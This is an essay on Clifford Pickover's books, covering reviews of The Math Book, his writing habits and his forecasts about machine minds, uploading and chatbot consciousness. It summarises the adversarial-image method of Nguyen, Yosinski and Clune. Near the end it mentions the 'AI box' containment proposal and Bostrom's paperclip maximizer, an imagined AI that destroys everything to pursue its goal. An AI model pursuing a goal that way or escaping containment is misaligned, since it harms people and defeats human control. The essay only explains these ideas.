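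The British Society for the History of Mathematics awarded the book its Neumann Prize in 2011, the strongest independent endorsement any of Pickover's books has received. That year the prize was worth £600, and the society limited it to books in English on the history of mathematics, written for a broad audience and published in 2009 or later. The prize therefore rewards what Pickover was attempting, a history that non-specialists would want to read.

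Mathematicians who reviewed the book generally liked it, but questioned what Pickover had put in and left out. Mainardi (2009), in *The Math Book*, missed four subjects:

- the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best use of limited resources
- the Black-Scholes equation for pricing financial options
- Markov chains, which describe processes whose next step depends only on the present state
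- the p-adic numbers, an alternative number system built on divisibility by a prime

Mainardi also doubted that *NUMB3RS*, an American television drama, was a milestone in mathematics. Pickover had included it because it created opportunities for teaching. He had warned in his introduction that most of the entries reflected his personal interests, and Mainardi accepted this as honest. Pickover knew about at least one of the omitted topics, the p-adic numbers, since he covers them in *A Passion for Mathematics*.

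Mainardi also caught an awkward misprint in the formula for the Mandelbrot set, which Pickover had spent years exploring. The book prints z + c instead of z² + c. With the printed formula, each iteration adds c again, so every orbit runs off in a straight line unless c is zero, and the set shrinks to a single point.

Swetz, in *Review of The Math Book* (2010), was warmer. He thought even a knowledgeable student of mathematics would find much new information in the book, and he had himself learned about the horned sphere and Brun's constant from it. He objected only that Pickover had ignored Chinese mathematics, above all the *Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art* of about 100 BCE, which Swetz considered possibly the most influential mathematics book ever written. "Ignored" is slightly too strong, because the book has an entry on magic squares under 2200 BCE, a date from Chinese legend. But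 omitting the *Nine Chapters* is a real fault in a book of milestones, and it is harder to excuse as personal taste than including a television show.

Alvy (2019) considered the book the best of the year in *El libro de las matemáticas*, a review of the Spanish edition. However, Alvy found some of the texts too short and counted barely ten entries between the years 400 and 1100. The Kindle version was also disappointing because it put the pictures after the explanations. This matters more than in most books because the explanations rely heavily on the facing pictures.

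The format was successful enough that Pickover and his publisher, Sterling, used it again in *The Physics Book* (2011) and *The Medical Book* (2012). He later wrote chronologies of other subjects, including artificial intelligence.

### Writing out of order and thinking across fields

When Cook asked how he found time to write so much, Pickover replied that some people play golf on weekends and he prefers to write. He does not start at the beginning of a book, but notes down ideas that come to him during the day or when he is half asleep and adds them wherever they belong. He compared this to painting, where an artist adds a twig to a tree here and some foam to a wave there, and to Marcel Proust, who filled the margins of typed drafts with new details and had the pages retyped. Pickover said he would find it very difficult to write books without a word processor.

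The method probably helps to explain the books' strengths and weaknesses. It suits a collection of 250 entries, where a new detail can improve one entry without affecting the others. It is riskier in a book with a continuous argument, such as *The Paradox of God*, where each part has to prepare for the next. But many writers work out of order and still produce tightly argued books, so the method can't be the whole explanation.

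Pickover also told Cook that he preferred being a generalist, and that if he ran a foundation for scientists he would reserve some of the money for generalists. He argued that specialists can develop blind spots after years of concentrating on one topic. Generalists could look for problems that several fields share and try to solve them with a single approach. The move of his symmetrized dot patterns from speech to machinery is a modest example of this, though specialists in machinery recognized the use and adapted the method.

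He also wanted these generalists, whom he called "Facilitators", to study technology's effects across many fields as it advanced faster in the 21st century, and to find ways to help people absorb advances that "outstrip our comprehension". He didn't explain how a foundation would choose them or tell whether they had succeeded, which is harder with generalists because no single field has the expertise to judge their work.

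## Artificial intelligence and the future of mind in his writing

Pickover wrote about creative computers in 1991 and later about minds that might outlive their bodies. His clearest statement on machine minds is a short 2015 essay in which he predicts that people will merge with computers. His longest treatment of the subject is an illustrated history of artificial intelligence, published in 2019 and revised in 2024.

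### Machine poetry and immortality

*Computers and the Imagination*, the book with the spider-web simulation, also discusses computer-generated poetry and fiction, according to *Pickover, Clifford A. 1957-*. Programs of that period often wrote poems by filling a fixed pattern, such as adjective, noun, verb, adjective, noun, with words picked at random from lists. The result might be "silent clocks devour yellow rivers." With 100 words for each of the five places, a program can produce ten billion lines. It has no information about what the words mean, so readers have to supply any meaning, much as people looking at a biomorph supply the idea that it is alive.

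Today's chatbots learn from vast amounts of text, but people still disagree about whether they are creative. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, surveyed 212 members of the public and 76 AI practitioners from academia and industry. They found that 74% of the public and 32% of practitioners strongly believed that AI cannot be creative. They suggest that practitioners may be more willing to count a new combination of existing ideas as creative. The word-list programs might also meet that standard, which is a reason to want a stricter one.

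Pickover edited *Visions of the Future* (1993), a book about art, technology and computing in the next century. Because it is an edited collection, it is weak evidence of his own expectations.

Despite its title, much of *A Beginner's Guide to Immortality* (2007) consists of portraits of unusual people, among them the writer Truman Capote, the composer John Cage and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted in 2005 that humans would merge with their machines. The subtitle also includes "quantum resurrection," an idea Pickover returned to in *Death and the Afterlife* (2015). In this scenario, long after the last stars have burned out, random fluctuations would very occasionally assemble particles into complicated objects. Given unlimited time, some of these objects would be brains with exactly the memories of people who had died.

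This assumes that time is unlimited and that a brain with a dead person's memories is that person. The second assumption also matters for his later forecasts. *The Heaven Virus*, also from 2007, is a novel about the afterlife, so it shows his interest in the subject but not what he believed would happen.

### A brain made of bicycle parts

In 2015 the online magazine Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. In his answer, *We Will Become One*, Pickover (2015) begins by writing that if thinking and consciousness result from patterns of brain cells and their components, then moving assemblies of bicycle parts could reproduce a person's thoughts, emotions and memories. This is substrate independence, the view that a mind depends on a pattern of activity and not on the material that carries it.

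Pickover admits that a bicycle brain would have to be very big. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so at one cubic meter of parts per neuron the machine would fill 86 cubic kilometers. If the parts moved a thousand times more slowly than neurons fire, a thought that takes a person one second would take the machine about 17 minutes. Someone who accepts substrate independence can accept a mind this large and slow, so neither figure is an objection in principle.

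He adds that the movements of termites, or of slender tree limbs in the wind, could in principle carry a mind too. The tree limbs are a much worse example than the bicycle parts. In a brain, each cell's activity helps cause what other cells do next, and a builder could gear bicycle parts together to reproduce this. The wind pushes branches from outside. Even if the branches happened to trace the pattern of someone's thoughts for a minute, a different question would not have made them move differently. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar point in 1996 in reply to the suggestion that even a rock could count as running any program. A defensible version of substrate independence therefore requires the right causes and effects, not just the right movements.

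The neuroscientist Anil Seth questions this premise. He argues in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), cited in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026), that consciousness may depend on being alive. A program can run unchanged on different computers, but a brain's activity can't be separated so neatly from its material. What a neuron does depends on its chemistry and on keeping itself alive, and much of the brain's work is regulating the body. On this view, a bicycle brain might only simulate a mind, just as a weather model simulates rain without getting anything wet. Another contributor to Edge's *WHAT DO YOU THINK ABOUT MACHINES THAT THINK?* (2015) similarly objected that machines have no social lives and no evolved, living bodies.

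Chalmers also gives the best reply. He imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do exactly the same job, so the person goes on talking and behaving as before. If consciousness requires living cells, it must fade or vanish at some stage while the person keeps insisting that nothing has changed, which Chalmers finds hard to believe. The argument is good, but it assumes that an artificial part could do exactly the same job as a living cell, which Seth doubts. Pickover's "if" is therefore essential, but by the middle of the essay he drops it and predicts that machines will show emotions and that people will merge with them.

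### Knowing facts, knowing how and knowing fear

Pickover next asks what it would mean for such a machine to know something, and distinguishes three kinds of knowledge. Factual knowledge includes knowing that France fought the Kingdom of Dahomey under King Béhanzin. Procedural knowledge is the ability to do something, such as cook a soufflé or shoot a medieval crossbow. He points out that people can read about how to shoot a crossbow accurately without being able to do it. The third kind comes from direct experience, as when someone says "I know fear."

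Computers have made obvious progress on the first two. Pickover used the game of Go as an example of procedural knowledge, and about a year later Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

Direct experience is much harder to assess. A machine might state every known fact about fear, and even run from danger, without feeling anything. Pickover does not explain how a machine would acquire this kind of knowledge or how anyone could check that it had. He focuses instead on how a machine interacts with people, arguing that intelligence is less interesting when it is trapped in a program that cannot respond. That is reasonable if the question is which machines will impress people, but it does not address whether a machine can feel.

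### Machines that people consider conscious

Pickover predicts that "certainly within this century" some computers will respond in such a way that anyone who interacts with them will consider them conscious and deeply thoughtful.

This is a forecast about people's opinions, and it could come true even if no computer ever has an experience. Chatbots learn from text by humans, who often describe their feelings, so a chatbot can write convincingly about fear whether or not it feels any. Its denials are unreliable too, since developers can train a model to deny being conscious.

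Many people already think AI might be conscious. In a 2024 survey of 300 US adults by Clara Colombatto of the University of Waterloo and Steve Fleming of University College London, 67% attributed at least some possibility of consciousness to ChatGPT, according to Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*. Colombatto told the University of Waterloo that for most of the public "AI consciousness is already a reality." That goes too far, because someone who sees a small chance that ChatGPT is conscious does not consider it conscious.

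Fewer people say yes when a question sets a stricter standard. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) cites a study by Anthis and colleagues in which about 20% of a representative sample of US adults thought sentient AI already existed. In Loakman and Lin's survey, which people answered in 2025, about half of respondents strongly rejected the idea that AI can think or be conscious. The respondents were mostly Europeans recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the result may not hold for the general public.

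Even experts can form this impression. Loakman and Lin mention the Google engineer who said in 2022 that the company's LaMDA language model was sentient, a claim that most of the field dismissed. Colombatto and Fleming also found that people who used ChatGPT more often were more likely to attribute consciousness to it. Using a chatbot may make it seem more conscious, or people who are inclined to see a mind in it may use it more. A single survey is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

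On this evidence, Pickover was right that computers would persuade some people, and they did so early in the century. But he predicted that by 2100 a computer would convince anyone who used it, and none has come close yet. The more convincing chatbots become, however, the less anyone could infer from universal agreement about what is happening inside them.

### Merging and surviving

Pickover expects people to merge with computers, and he considers this more important than computers seeming conscious. People will share their thoughts and memories with the machines. Their organs may "turn to dust," he writes, but their "Elysian essences will survive."

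Marcelo Gleiser, a physicist at Dartmouth College, took a more modest view in the same series. In *Welcome To Your Transhuman Self*, Gleiser (2015) argues that people are already transhuman, citing someone who forgets a phone on the way to work and no longer feels like the same person. If depending on a device counts as a merger, it happened years ago, but Pickover means something much stronger. Brain implants already let some paralyzed people move a cursor or produce speech through a computer, but these devices decode a narrow range of signals and do not transfer memories.

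Even a complete transfer might not save anyone's life. In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider objects that a computer could copy the pattern of a person's brain while the brain went on working. The brain and the copy would then have the same memories, but they could not both be the original person. If the copy is someone else when the brain survives, it is hard to see why destroying the brain would make the copy the person who died.

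Derek Parfit had given the best reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He accepted that a duplicate might not be the same person, but argued that people should care instead about whether someone in the future has the right kind of continuity with their memories, intentions and character. On that view, a copy could be about as good as ordinary survival. Pickover tells readers that their essences will survive, whereas on Parfit's view they might only have a successor, but would have little reason to mind.

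A gradual merger is easier to defend than copying. If a person slowly came to rely on electronic memory while the brain declined, there would never be two beings with a claim to the same identity. But this defense also depends on substrate independence, because the electronic parts must be able to carry consciousness.

Pickover also expects merged minds to live several simulated lives for each real one. A programmer might come home from work and be a knight at a medieval banquet, then spend the next evening in Renaissance Italy eating plover and pigeon. Pickover had been patenting inventions for virtual worlds for years when he made this prediction. It is the least speculative part of the merger, because most of it requires convincing sights and sounds, which headsets can already provide to some extent. Simulating taste would be harder.

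### The Riemann hypothesis without a merger

Among the things that hybrid minds might do, Pickover lists solving the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns the zeta function. When s is a complex number with a real part greater than 1, the function is

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to other values of s. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. According to the hypothesis, all the other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2.

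This limits how much the number of primes can differ from the usual estimate. Below one million, the estimate is about 78,628 and the true count is 78,498, a difference of 130. The hypothesis implies that this difference can be no more than about 550, and it gives a similar limit for larger numbers, which nobody could check one by one.

On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the proof, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

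Pickover had guessed well about the problem, but the proof came from a person and a separate program working together without sharing their thoughts in his sense. Claude did much of the technical work in areas that Alpöge did not know well, and Alpöge released the proof before he had mastered all the mathematics around it. A merged mind would presumably not have that difficulty. The result is good evidence for Pickover's view that computers would become formidable mathematicians, but it is also a reason to doubt that people must merge with them to benefit.

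He also mentioned baryon asymmetry, the puzzle of why the universe contains so much more matter than antimatter. Physicists would have to test any explanation against measurements, so a proof alone would not be enough.

More broadly, Pickover predicts that computers or hybrids will surpass humans in every area, including art and music. This prediction is harder to judge for art and music than for mathematics because people disagree about what counts as better. Loakman and Lin point to research in which people rated work lower when they believed that AI had made it, regardless of its other qualities. A computer could therefore match a human artist's work and still be rated lower.

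### Fooled by static

Pickover ends the otherwise confident essay with a warning that image-recognition programs sometimes classify random static as an animal with near certainty. He asks what else will fool the thinking machines of the future.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had demonstrated the effect shortly before, in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*. They used a process modeled on evolution, in which a program generated images, kept those that a neural network rated most likely to show, for example, a cheetah, altered them slightly and repeated the cycle. Some of the resulting images looked like static to people, but the network classified them with more than 99% confidence.

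The phrase "random static" is slightly misleading because the program had searched for images that exploited the network's weaknesses. The network also had to divide its confidence among 1,000 fixed labels, none of which meant "nothing recognizable." The experiment still supports Pickover's main point, that a machine can classify ordinary pictures well and yet see them very differently from the way a person does.

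This warning raises a problem for his own forecast. If people merged their minds with systems that strangers could fool in this way, they might have trouble noticing the errors, which would feel like their own perceptions. Pickover does not discuss this problem or propose safeguards. Mathematics has at least a partial remedy, since a program like Lean can check a proof without relying on the model that wrote it. No equally reliable method exists for checking whether a system has correctly recognized an animal in a picture, let alone for checking a shared memory.

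### An illustrated history of AI

Pickover returned to machine errors in *Artificial Intelligence: An Illustrated History*, whose first edition includes an entry on adversarial patches, printed designs that make an image-recognition program misread a scene. It is an illustrated chronology, like *The Math Book*. The revised paperback, *Artificial Intelligence* (Pickover, 2024), has more than 100 entries in 240 pages, or little more than two pages each, including pictures. The entries range from medieval robots and Boolean algebra, the logic of true and false that underlies digital circuits, to facial recognition and neural networks. The book also covers mythology, medicine, philosophy and popular culture.

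One entry in the first edition describes Gottfried Leibniz's 1714 thought experiment about a thinking machine as large as a mill. Leibniz argued that a visitor walking around inside would see parts pushing one another, but nothing that explained perception. The thought experiment is very similar to Pickover's bicycle brain, but Leibniz drew the opposite conclusion.

The 2024 edition adds ChatGPT and DALL-E, a program that makes pictures from written descriptions. DALL-E appeared in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2022, both after the first edition. But a printed history of AI dates quickly, and the revision came out more than two years before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

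The publisher has marketed the book partly on fear. Its description of the first edition mentioned the threat to humanity if AI grew out of control, and its description of the second refers to the "very real fear that AI will alter the course of humanity." These are the publisher's words and may not reflect Pickover's opinion. In the Edge essay, he looks forward to the merger.

The book does cover dangers, though. The first edition has entries on the "AI box," a proposal to keep a powerful AI from affecting the outside world, and on the paperclip maximizer, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary machine that pursues a harmless-sounding goal so single-mindedly that it destroys everything else. Pickover was explaining other people's ideas, which is different from recommending them as policy, and it is unclear what rules for AI, if any, he would support. His 2009 proposal to fund generalists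 who would study the effects of technology might help people notice such dangers earlier, but it would not restrict what anyone could build.
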